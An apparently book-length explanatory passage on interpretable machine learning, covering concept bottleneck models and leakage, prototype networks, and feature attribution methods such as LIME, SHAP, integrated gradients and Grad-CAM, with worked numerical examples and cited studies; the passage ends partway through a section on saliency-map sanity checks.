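A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. An additive model would need a curve for each number, showing only how that number affects the prediction. But the meaning of a pixel depends on its neighbours. Two adjacent pixels mark an edge if exactly one of them is dark, so neither is informative alone, and adding two separate curves can't detect the edge. Terms for pairs of numbers could, but there are about 11.3 billion possible pairs, and the outline of an object involves far more than two pixels. Small decision trees are also of little use on pixels, as noted earlier.

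Designers of readable image models use an opaque network to process the pixels and try to make the later steps readable. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict named concepts before the label, calls this selective interpretability. In these models, people can follow the reasoning from concepts to label but not from pixels to concepts.

### From image to concepts to label

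*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to convert an ordinary image network into this form by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". The network up to that layer computes a score for each concept, and a much smaller part after it predicts the label from those scores alone. Each training image needs a label and a value for every concept, but new images need neither.

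Training involves two losses. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from the concept marks, and the task loss measures how far the prediction is from the label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits the first part to the concept marks and the second part to the labels, using the true marks as its input. The two parts work together only once training is over.
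- Sequential training fits the first part in the same way, then fits the second part to the scores that the first part actually produces.
- Joint training fits both parts at once and minimises task loss + λ × concept loss. If λ is small, the network can shift the concept scores away from their named meaning whenever this improves the label.

They tested all three on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. For the X-rays, the model predicted the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts. For the birds, it chose among 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes.

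| Model | Knee X-rays: typical error, in grades | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and the sequential version needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. This is a favourable case, because radiologists use these ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, training the two parts separately lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points, while joint training reduced the drop to 2.4 points.

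The bird concept labels are also cleaner than real-world labels. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority label for each species. If more than half the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, they labeled every crow that way. All birds of a species therefore have the same values for the 112 attributes, which makes the attributes unusually good predictors of species.

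A bottleneck can also make a model more robust to changes in background. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50%. Several species share each attribute, so the attributes were less tied to any one background.

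### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose a model for skin lesions has two concepts and calculates

class score = 3 × irregular pigment − 2 × even border

The model flags a lesion as suspicious if the class score is above zero. A lesion that scores 0.2 for irregular pigment and 0.6 for the second concept gets a class score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model doesn't flag it. If a clinician sees irregular pigment and changes that concept score to 1, the class score becomes 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 and the model flags the lesion. Any pigment score above 0.4 would have been enough.

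Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, but this took corrections to several groups of attributes. No radiologist or birdwatcher took part, and for the birds the researchers assumed that people never misjudge a concept, so the gains in practice would probably be smaller.

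How much corrections help depends heavily on the training method. On the X-rays, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the other bottlenecks before any correction, but it was the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct, because its second part had learned from true concept values. A joint model with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true concepts, so a radiologist who fixed a real mistake in that model could have made its answer less accurate.

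### When concept scores carry unnamed information

A concept score leaks if it carries information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose doctors tend to lay a ruler beside lesions that worry them. Two lesions both have regular pigment and an even-border score of 0.3, but only the second photograph includes a ruler. The network gives the first a pigment score of 0.1 and the second 0.3. Anyone checking the concepts would count both pigment scores as correct, since both are well below 0.5. But the class scores are 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the model flags only the second lesion, because of the ruler. The explanation would show pigment as the cause of the difference. If a clinician corrected the pigment score to 0, the ruler would stop affecting the result, but the clinician would not find out that it had been doing so.

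*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes this kind of leakage, which concerns the label, from leakage about other concepts. For example, the pigment score might also reveal whether the border is even.

The simplest test for leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 and see how much accuracy falls. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) applied this test to artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the label. The model was highly accurate with unrounded scores, which could only be due to leakage, and rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%, as it should have. The test is less clear on real data, because rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about a concept.

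Other tests compare the model's concept scores with the true concept values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes the concepts least related to the label and trains two simple classifiers to predict the label, one from the concepts' true values and one from the model's scores for them. If the second predicts better, the scores leak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) instead calculates how much more information the scores contain about the label, and about each other, than the true values do. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of a similar measure depended on the classifier used to calculate it.

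A low leakage score can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck had a label-leakage score of 0.052, while a design called ECBM had only 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, which means the concepts didn't explain the prediction. Evaluations therefore need to check whether changing the concepts changes the label, as well as whether the concepts leak.

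When nobody has recorded the true concepts, researchers can test a model by replacing its concept names with nonsense. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave an existing method, VLG-CBM, random phrases such as "bird pizza" as concepts. VLG-CBM was still about as accurate as the opaque network, using only one or two concepts per prediction. It assigns each concept to certain species and looks for it only in pictures of those species, so learning to detect "bird pizza" was almost the same as learning to detect a species. When De Santis and colleagues looked for each concept in all the pictures, accuracy fell substantially with both random and real names.

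### Is some leakage worth having?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that it is, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 of the bird attributes, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model that added 500 unnamed units beside the concepts reached 73.3%.

Unnamed units often make corrections useless, because the second part of the model can predict the label without using the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by adding a loss that measures the error in the predicted label when every concept is set to its true value. With this loss, correcting concepts improved accuracy. For a typical species, about four of the five largest weights were on the same concepts as in the strict model, which is about the same overlap as between two strict models trained from different starting points.

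This is good evidence that a model can leak and still respond properly to corrections, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the predictions. A strict bottleneck calculates every label, right or wrong, from named concepts alone. Espinosa Zarlenga says that it can't fully explain its predictions either if concepts are missing, but this seems wrong for the step from concepts to label. In the other model, the unnamed units add almost 26 points of accuracy, so for many birds the named concepts are only part of the reason for the prediction. Such a model could still be a reasonable choice if each explanation included the share of the class score that came from unnamed units.

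### What concept labels cost

Marking 112 attributes on 11,788 photographs takes about 1.3 million judgements. De Santis and colleagues note that a single non-expert made each of the original judgements on the bird data, and that some distinctions, such as a red belly versus a rufous one, are subjective. Medical concepts need specialists to label them, but Koh and colleagues point out that this may add little work if a doctor has to look at the image anyway, and that good concepts can reduce the number of images needed.

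A cheaper option is to ask a language model which concepts to use. But the model has no access to the data, and De Santis and colleagues found that its lists for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report".

### Taking concepts from the network itself

De Santis and colleagues, who work at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, instead look for concepts that a trained network already uses. Their method, M-CBM, has four steps:

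1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activity of the opaque network.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate one of the autoencoder's features and ten that don't, and ask it to name the concept.
3. Ask GPT-4.1 to mark whether the concept is present in about 1,000 images.
4. Train a new concept layer on those marks, then a linear model that predicts the label from a few concepts.

XNNTab, the tabular method described earlier, predicts directly from its autoencoder's features. De Santis and colleagues add the third and fourth steps because a feature's name is only a guess about what activates it. Training a new layer on the marks ties the concept more closely to its name.

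To keep explanations short, the researchers multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many concepts make up 95% of the total. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three are enough. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes this as a limit of five concepts per prediction. The paper's limit is looser, because five is an average and the remaining concepts can contribute up to 5%. The average also covers every possible label, including the wrong ones, so the explanation for the chosen label may need more than five.

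| Images | Opaque network | M-CBM, five concepts on average | Best other bottleneck tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

M-CBM was clearly more accurate than the other bottlenecks but 3 to 7 points less accurate than the opaque networks it started from. It lost the most accuracy on skin lesions, where an explanation would probably matter most. De Santis told MIT News that there is still a trade-off to address.

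Allowing more concepts improves accuracy, but much of the improvement may be leakage. On the bird images, M-CBM was more accurate with real names than with random words when it used three to five concepts, but about equally accurate with either when it used ten or more. Even with few concepts, the random-word versions were far more accurate than guessing, so a limit of five reduces leakage without removing it.

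The concept marks are cheap but unreliable. GPT-4.1 marked images in batches of 25, which kept the cost to about $0.14 per concept, or $370 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. It agreed with the human marks on the birds 69.5% of the time. Showing it one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the ImageNet cost to $9,250. Some of the disagreement is due to errors in the human marks.

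The explanations can still help locate a mistake. In one case, M-CBM wrongly diagnosed a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, largely because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero produced the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist could check whether the nests were there, but couldn't see why the network had detected them.

### Comparing patches with training images

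Prototype networks can be trained without concept names or annotations. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, which classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs.

An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, which are lists of numbers describing different regions. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in total, and each is a vector of the same kind. It measures the distance d between a prototype and all 49 vectors, keeps the smallest, and converts it into a similarity score:

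similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a distance of 1 scores 0.7. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a prototype head of that species, and the wing scored 4.4 against a prototype wing.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each image has a region close to a prototype of its own species and far from the prototypes of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of the same species, so that every prototype corresponds to a real picture. The third refits the final weights and pushes the weights linking each prototype to other species towards zero. This discourages reasoning such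 as "it is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker".

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the original network. On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet was more accurate in two cases and less accurate in four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. Adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8%, close to that of the best ordinary networks. This comparison favors ProtoPNet, because ordinary networks usually improve when combined too. The combined model also has three times as many prototypes for a reader to consider. On uncropped photographs, single ProtoPNets classified only 73 to 76% of birds correctly, and a combination of three classified 80.8% correctly.

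### Patches that look different to people

ProtoPNet's explanations are faithful in one respect, because the similarity scores it shows are the ones it adds up. But it computes those scores from distances between vectors inside an opaque network, and its training doesn't require close vectors to come from patches that look alike to people. Chen and colleagues found that the patches nearest to a prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the yellow wing stripes of one warbler species. Most exceptions were background prototypes, which they could remove automatically.

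Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that this agreement can fail. After they added noise that people could barely see, ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's belly. Image compression, which hardly changes how a photograph looks, could also alter the similarity scores. A user comparing the two patches could not tell what the network had found similar about them.

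Even when two patches look alike, the pictures don't show whether the match depends on colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a separate method for explaining ProtoPNet's prototypes, which makes part of the explanation post hoc again. The box drawn around a patch is also approximate. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and draws the box around the highest values, but in a deep network each vector also depends on pixels well outside its own region.

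### Both approaches in 2025 and 2026

Research on concept bottlenecks is growing quickly. Knab and colleagues' survey includes 2 papers from 2020, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. Many recent methods get their concepts from language models or image-and-text models. For example, *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts features from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, and uses a language model to reject concepts that only describe the background. Knab and colleagues still consider it an open problem to find a set of concepts that is complete enough for the task and small enough for people to inspect. Koh and colleagues' original method remains a sensible place to start for tasks where specialists already agree on the concepts, such as grading knee X-rays.

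Some recent work tries to make prototype networks easier to repair. In 2025, Jon Donnelly and colleagues, including Chen and Rudin, published a method that finds a Rashomon set of final weights for one trained ProtoPNet. Without retraining the network, a user can reject a prototype, such as one that matches the background, and switch to weights that don't use it. But the user has to recognise the bad prototype from its picture, which is difficult if the match depends on something people can't see.

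## Attributing a prediction to its inputs

An organisation that keeps an opaque model can use feature attribution methods to explain a particular prediction. These methods give each feature a number for its contribution, such as 20 points of risk for high debt. Like other post hoc explanations, they do not reduce the model's accuracy, but they are not completely faithful to how it works.

The numbers also depend on choices the user has to make. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) compared more than twenty methods and concluded that none is free of assumptions. One assumption is about what it means to remove a feature. Most models can't run if a value such as the debt is missing, so another value has to replace it.

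### LIME: fitting a line around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It uses only the model's outputs, so it works on any model that a user can query:

1. Divide the case into parts a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off. Switching off a word deletes it, and switching off a patch turns it grey.
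3. Run the model on every copy and record the predictions.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ (sigma) sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted copies, using at most K parts. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The four possible copies of the loan applicant with both high debt and late payments are the four rows of the loan table. With equal weights, LIME returns the additive line fitted earlier, so debt gets 20 points and late payments get 30. If the weight halves with each problem switched off, debt gets 23.3 and late payments get 33.3. If the weight falls to a tenth each time, they get 28.2 and 38.2. Changing only σ therefore changes the attributions for the same model and applicant.

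Ribeiro and colleagues timed LIME on a laptop in 2016, using 5,000 copies per explanation. Explaining one prediction took under 3 seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for a large image network. Hardware has improved since then, but LIME still queries the model once per copy.

Even an approximate explanation can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that one prediction relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. After LIME identified the word, the developers could confirm the problem by counting the posts that contained it in each class, without trusting the explanation.

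LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of the parts into which it divides the input. If a model labels photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint, no single patch is responsible, and a list of patches will be misleading. A straight line may also fit the model badly, even close to the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the line matches the model on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

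### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, criticised LIME's weights as heuristic. Their own method, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine revealing an applicant's features one at a time, in random order. Each feature gets the change in the prediction at the moment it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

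φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and S ranges over every set of features that excludes feature i. |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each of the two orders has a weight of one half.

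Shapley proved that this is the only formula with all four of these properties:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting value v(nothing known).
- Two features that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares.
- A feature that never changes v gets zero.
- If v is the sum of two other such functions, each attribution is the sum of the attributions for those two.

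Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from slightly different conditions. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. However, these proofs all take v as given. They establish how to divide the credit only after someone has decided what the model predicts when a feature is unknown.

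### Three answers for the same applicant

The applicant with both problems has a predicted risk of 60%. One option is to set unknown features to "no", which compares this applicant with one who has neither problem.

The other two options compare the applicant with a whole population. Suppose half the bank's applicants have both problems and the other half have neither, so the average predicted risk is 35%. If only the debt is known, the bank can fill in late payments from an applicant picked at random. The prediction is then 60% half the time and 20% half the time, so the average is 40%. If only the late payments are known, the same method gives 45%, the average of 60% and 30%. Researchers call this the interventional or marginal approach.

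The conditional approach instead looks only at applicants who really do have high debt. They all have late payments too, so their average risk is 60%. Everyone with late payments also has high debt, so the average for that group is the same.

| How to treat an unknown feature | Nothing known | Debt known | Late payments known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to "no" | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
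| Fill it in independently | 35 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Condition on what is known | 35 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Each attribution is the average of two steps, one where the feature comes first and one where it comes second:

| How to treat an unknown feature | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to "no" | (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 | (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 |
| Fill it in independently | (5 + 15) / 2 = 10 | (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 |
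| Condition on what is known | (25 + 0) / 2 = 12.5 | (25 + 0) / 2 = 12.5 |

All three rows are correct Shapley values, but they measure different things. The 20 and 30 divide up the 50-point difference between this applicant's risk and that of someone with neither problem. The 10 and 15 measure how the model responds, relative to its average prediction, when each input varies separately. The 12.5s measure how much we learn about the prediction from knowing each fact. They are equal because, in this population, we can infer either fact from the other.

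Filling in features independently makes the attributions depend on predictions for applicants with only one of the problems, and this population contains no such applicants. If the model gave applicants with only high debt a risk of 0% instead of 20%, the attributions would change from 10 and 15 to 5 and 20, even though every real applicant's prediction would stay the same. Models are seldom trained on such cases, so their predictions for them may be close to arbitrary.

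Conditioning avoids those cases but can assign credit to a feature the model does not use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) constructs a model that outputs its first feature, which is 0 or 1, and adds a second feature correlated with the first. Suppose the two agree 90% of the time and both are 1 for the case in question. The prediction is 0.5 above average, and conditioning assigns 0.3 of that to the first feature and 0.2 to the second. Independent replacement assigns zero to the second feature.

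Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should credit a feature the model doesn't use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) recounts that some consider this paradoxical, while others want explanations to capture indirect influence. An auditor might want to know that a lender's model tracks ethnicity through postcodes, even if ethnicity is not an input. But crediting ethnicity would mislead a developer looking for a bug. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither approach is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

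The name SHAP covers more than one version of the method. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditioning on the known features, but the general-purpose estimate in the same paper assumes that features are independent. Anyone reading a chart of SHAP values therefore needs to know how the software treated unknown features and which population it used for comparison.

### Computing Shapley values

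The exact calculation evaluates 2^M sets for M features, so it is generally impractical beyond about 20 features, according to Sarpong and Commey. The pneumonia model described earlier has 46 features, or about 70 trillion sets. One solution is to average over a random sample of orders. The estimate is right on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders.

Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, instead fits a line as LIME does, with weights chosen to produce Shapley values. A copy with s of the M features switched on gets the weight

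(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the line to match the model exactly in those two cases. In the comparison with a problem-free applicant, the line must give 10% with neither problem and 60% with both. The two remaining copies have equal weight, so the best line overshoots both by 10 points and gives debt 20 and late payments 30. Equally weighted LIME gave the same result, but with three or more features the two methods generally differ.

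Kernel SHAP can require a lot of computation because it usually fills in unknown features from several background cases. With 2,000 sampled sets and 100 background borrowers, explaining the result for one applicant takes 200,000 predictions.

Models made of decision trees allow a much faster calculation. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes Tree SHAP, which sends all the sets of features down each tree together. At each split, the sets that include the feature tested there follow the applicant's branch, and the others follow both branches in proportion to the number of training cases in each. The algorithm only has to record what share of the sets of each size reaches each leaf.

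*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the worst-case time as proportional to T × L × D², for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. The payment-fraud system described earlier has 250 trees and 87 inputs. If each tree had 64 leaves and a depth of 6, the formula would give 576,000 steps, while there are about 10²⁶ possible sets of inputs to list.

"Exact" here means exact for a particular choice of v. If v uses the proportions of training cases at each split, the attributions can depend on how the tree is arranged, even when every prediction stays the same. Suppose nearly all applicants have both problems or neither, in equal numbers, with just enough exceptions for the loan tree to have four leaves. If the tree splits on late payments first, the applicant with both problems gets about 2.5 points for debt and 22.5 for late payments. If it splits on debt first, the same applicant gets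 about 20 for debt and 5 for late payments.

A different version of Tree SHAP avoids this by filling in unknown features from background data. The two versions may often differ little in practice. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found them practically indistinguishable on 13 real data sets. But they compared curves averaged over many cases, so the two versions could still disagree about individual applicants.

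### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

Attributions for a neural network can take less computation, because the procedure that trains the network can also calculate slopes. The slope, or gradient, of the output with respect to one input is how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. The slopes for all the pixels in a photograph form a saliency map. Computing the map takes a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which produces every slope at once.

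A slope can be close to zero for an input that matters a lot. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. An image network that already gives "dog" a probability close to 1 may behave the same way. Slightly brightening the dog's ear would then have almost no effect on the output, so the ear would look unimportant.

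Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients as a remedy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The user picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and averages the slopes along the way:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The number α (alpha) runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example above, the average slope is 0.993, so the feature gets full credit. The exact attributions always add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. Software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. If the approximate attributions don't add up to this difference, the user needs more steps.

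The two small networks from the first section show how gradients can depend on inputs that never occur. For the applicant with both problems:

| Network | Slope: debt | Slope: late payments | Integrated gradients: debt | Integrated gradients: late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | 30 | 60 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Three units | 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Integrated gradients start here from an applicant with neither problem. Both networks give the same risks for all four kinds of applicant and differ only for inputs in between, such as half a late payment. In the two-unit network, unit b switches on two-thirds of the way along the path, so its slope of 20 for debt applies only over the last third, and debt gets 10 + 20/3 = 16.7. In the three-unit network, the unit for "both at once" switches on halfway, so debt gets 10 + 20/2 = 20. This reliance on impossible inputs matters less for photographs,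 where a pixel can be half as bright.

The choice of baseline causes larger problems for images. If the baseline is black, a completely black pixel gets no credit, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. A network might detect a skin cancer by its dark centre, which the explanation would leave out. Sarpong and Commey cite findings by Pascal Sturmfels and colleagues that changing from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most attributions. Expected gradients, a variant of the method, averages over many real inputs as baselines. The attributions then depend on a collection of images instead of a single one, and take more passes to compute.

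### Grad-CAM heat maps

Many image explanations highlight regions instead of single pixels. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a widely used method for convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. The last scanning layer produces a set of coarse grids, often 7 × 7 for a 224 × 224 pixel photograph. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position.

Grad-CAM calculates the slope of the chosen class score with respect to every cell. The average slope over a grid becomes that grid's weight. The heat map is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values set to zero:

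heat at a position = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Suppose one pattern has a weight of 0.5 and another has a weight of −0.4. Where their strengths are 3 and 2, the heat is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. Where they are 1 and 4, the sum is −1.1 and the map shows nothing. The program then stretches the grid over the photograph, and in this example each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. The smooth edges in the picture come from this stretching and carry no information about the model.

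Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass, and the user chooses the class and the layer. It is useful for spotting a network that relies on the wrong part of an image, such as a ruler beside a skin lesion. But a highlighted lesion doesn't show whether the network used its colour, border or something else. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, which hides evidence against the class, and averages the slopes, which can highlight places that contributed little to the score. A later variant, HiResCAM, fixes the averaging problem by multiplying each cell by its own slope before adding up the grids.

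### Costs, choices and common mistakes

| Method | Cost of one explanation | User's choices | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | One query per copy, often thousands | Parts, closeness, length | Ignoring how badly the line fits |
| Kernel SHAP | Sampled sets × background cases | Background data, number of sets | Trusting predictions for impossible cases |
| Tree SHAP | Time proportional to T × L × D² | How to treat unknown features | Taking "exact" to mean there is only one answer |
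| Saliency map | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Which output to explain | Reading a flat slope as no influence |
| Integrated gradients | About 20–300 forward and backward passes | Baseline, number of steps | Leaving the baseline unstated |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Class, layer | Reading a coarse region as precise evidence |

With all of these methods, readers can mistake an attribution for a cause in the world, as they also do with the curves of an additive model. If a network had learned the asthma pattern, a faithful attribution would show asthma lowering the patient's predicted risk. The term "interventional" makes this mistake more likely, because it refers to changing an input to the model rather than something in the world. Paying off a real debt, for example, may also change a borrower's savings, late payments and other inputs.

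The other mistake is to forget that a single number per feature hides interactions. In the comparison with a problem-free applicant, debt gets 20 points, but removing the debt would lower the predicted risk from 60% to 30%, not to 40% as a reader might expect. Extended Shapley methods can report interactions separately, for example 10 points for debt, 20 for late payments and 20 for having both. With many features, the list of pairs becomes too long to read.

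Selbæk and Hammer's experiments give an idea of how much of a model attributions miss. They averaged the attributions for each value of each feature, added the resulting curves, and tried to reproduce the opaque model's predictions on new cases. SHAP's curves captured 80% of the variation in the predictions, and LIME's captured 54%. Rescaling each curve raised LIME's figure to 76%, since much of its shortfall came from attributions that were too small overall. These experiments test how well attributions describe the model in general, since each set of SHAP values already adds up correctly for its own case.

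Their results also raise the question of whether the opaque model was worth keeping. On the yes-or-no tasks, the opaque models predicted the real outcomes with an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.895 for the predictors built from SHAP curves and 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the data. Anyone who plans to explain a model with one curve per feature therefore has reason to try an additive model too, since its curves are the whole model.

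### Attribution in large language models

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the user must first decide which output to explain. A common choice is the log probability of the complete answer, given the prompt. The user can divide the credit for that output among tokens, sentences or whole documents.

ContextCite, published by Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues in 2024, applies LIME's approach to source documents. It deletes random sets of sentences from the material in the prompt, measures how probable the original answer remains, and fits a linear model with few non-zero coefficients. The researchers found that they could identify the relevant sentences with as few as 32 altered prompts. The method suits systems that answer from retrieved documents, where a user wants to know which passage supports a claim.

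Attributing an answer to smaller pieces of the prompt soon takes a lot of computation. Testing 1,000 altered versions of a 100,000-token prompt means processing about 100 million tokens to explain a single answer. Deleting single words can also produce text unlike anything in the training data, which is the same problem as the impossible loan applicant.

Gradients take far fewer passes, but they require access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't give if they offer the model only as an online service. Integrated gradients are also awkward for text. Text models represent each token as a list of numbers, and the baseline is often a list of zeros. The points on the path between the two don't correspond to any word and weren't in the model's training data.

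Attention weights take little compute to obtain but are unreliable, as noted earlier. Sarpong and Commey describe two methods that have become standard for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how information travels from the input to the output, but it ignores every other part of the network. Relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the prompt. It includes the other parts of the network and keeps the total constant at each layer, but it depends on the rule chosen for dividing the score.

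Giving each word a single score also misses interactions between words, as in "not bad". Justin Kang and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with SPEX, which searches for the few combinations of input parts that matter most. It can handle about 1,000 parts, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. On long inputs, it reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than attributions without interactions did. Its explanation is a list of word combinations, which is harder to read than highlighted text.

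Attribution is harder for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. If the user keeps the reasoning fixed and deletes a sentence from the prompt, the answer may hardly change, because the reasoning already contains the sentence's information. The sentence then gets little credit even if the whole answer depended on it. Letting the model reason afresh for each altered prompt captures that influence but takes far more computation. The reasoning also varies by chance between runs, so the user needs several runs per prompt to separate the sentence's effect from the noise.

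## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the model's computation, it would be the model, and nobody would need the opaque version. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and users who can't tell which people those are have little reason to trust it. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted in Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (2026), repeats this argument and adds that lawmakers could require interpretable models wherever they perform as well as opaque ones.

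An explanation can match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions, even though the model never uses race. She thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, included race as a variable, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

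Rudin's argument is strong against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but much weaker against an answer to one specific question. For example, "Clearing the debt would lower this applicant's risk from 60% to 30%" is simpler than the loan model and exactly true of it. The statement doesn't cover other applicants, but it doesn't need to in order to answer this applicant's question. Rudin accepts that many explanation methods produce useful summaries of a model's predictions, and objects mainly to calling them explanations. In practice, a method needs to answer the user's question correctly, and researchers have several ways to test whether it does.

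### Randomising the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a heat map that explains the network should change if someone replaces the weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this on Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the input, and recomputed the heat maps after each step. In a second test, they trained small networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but were no better than chance on new images, so their heat maps should also differ from those of a properly trained network.

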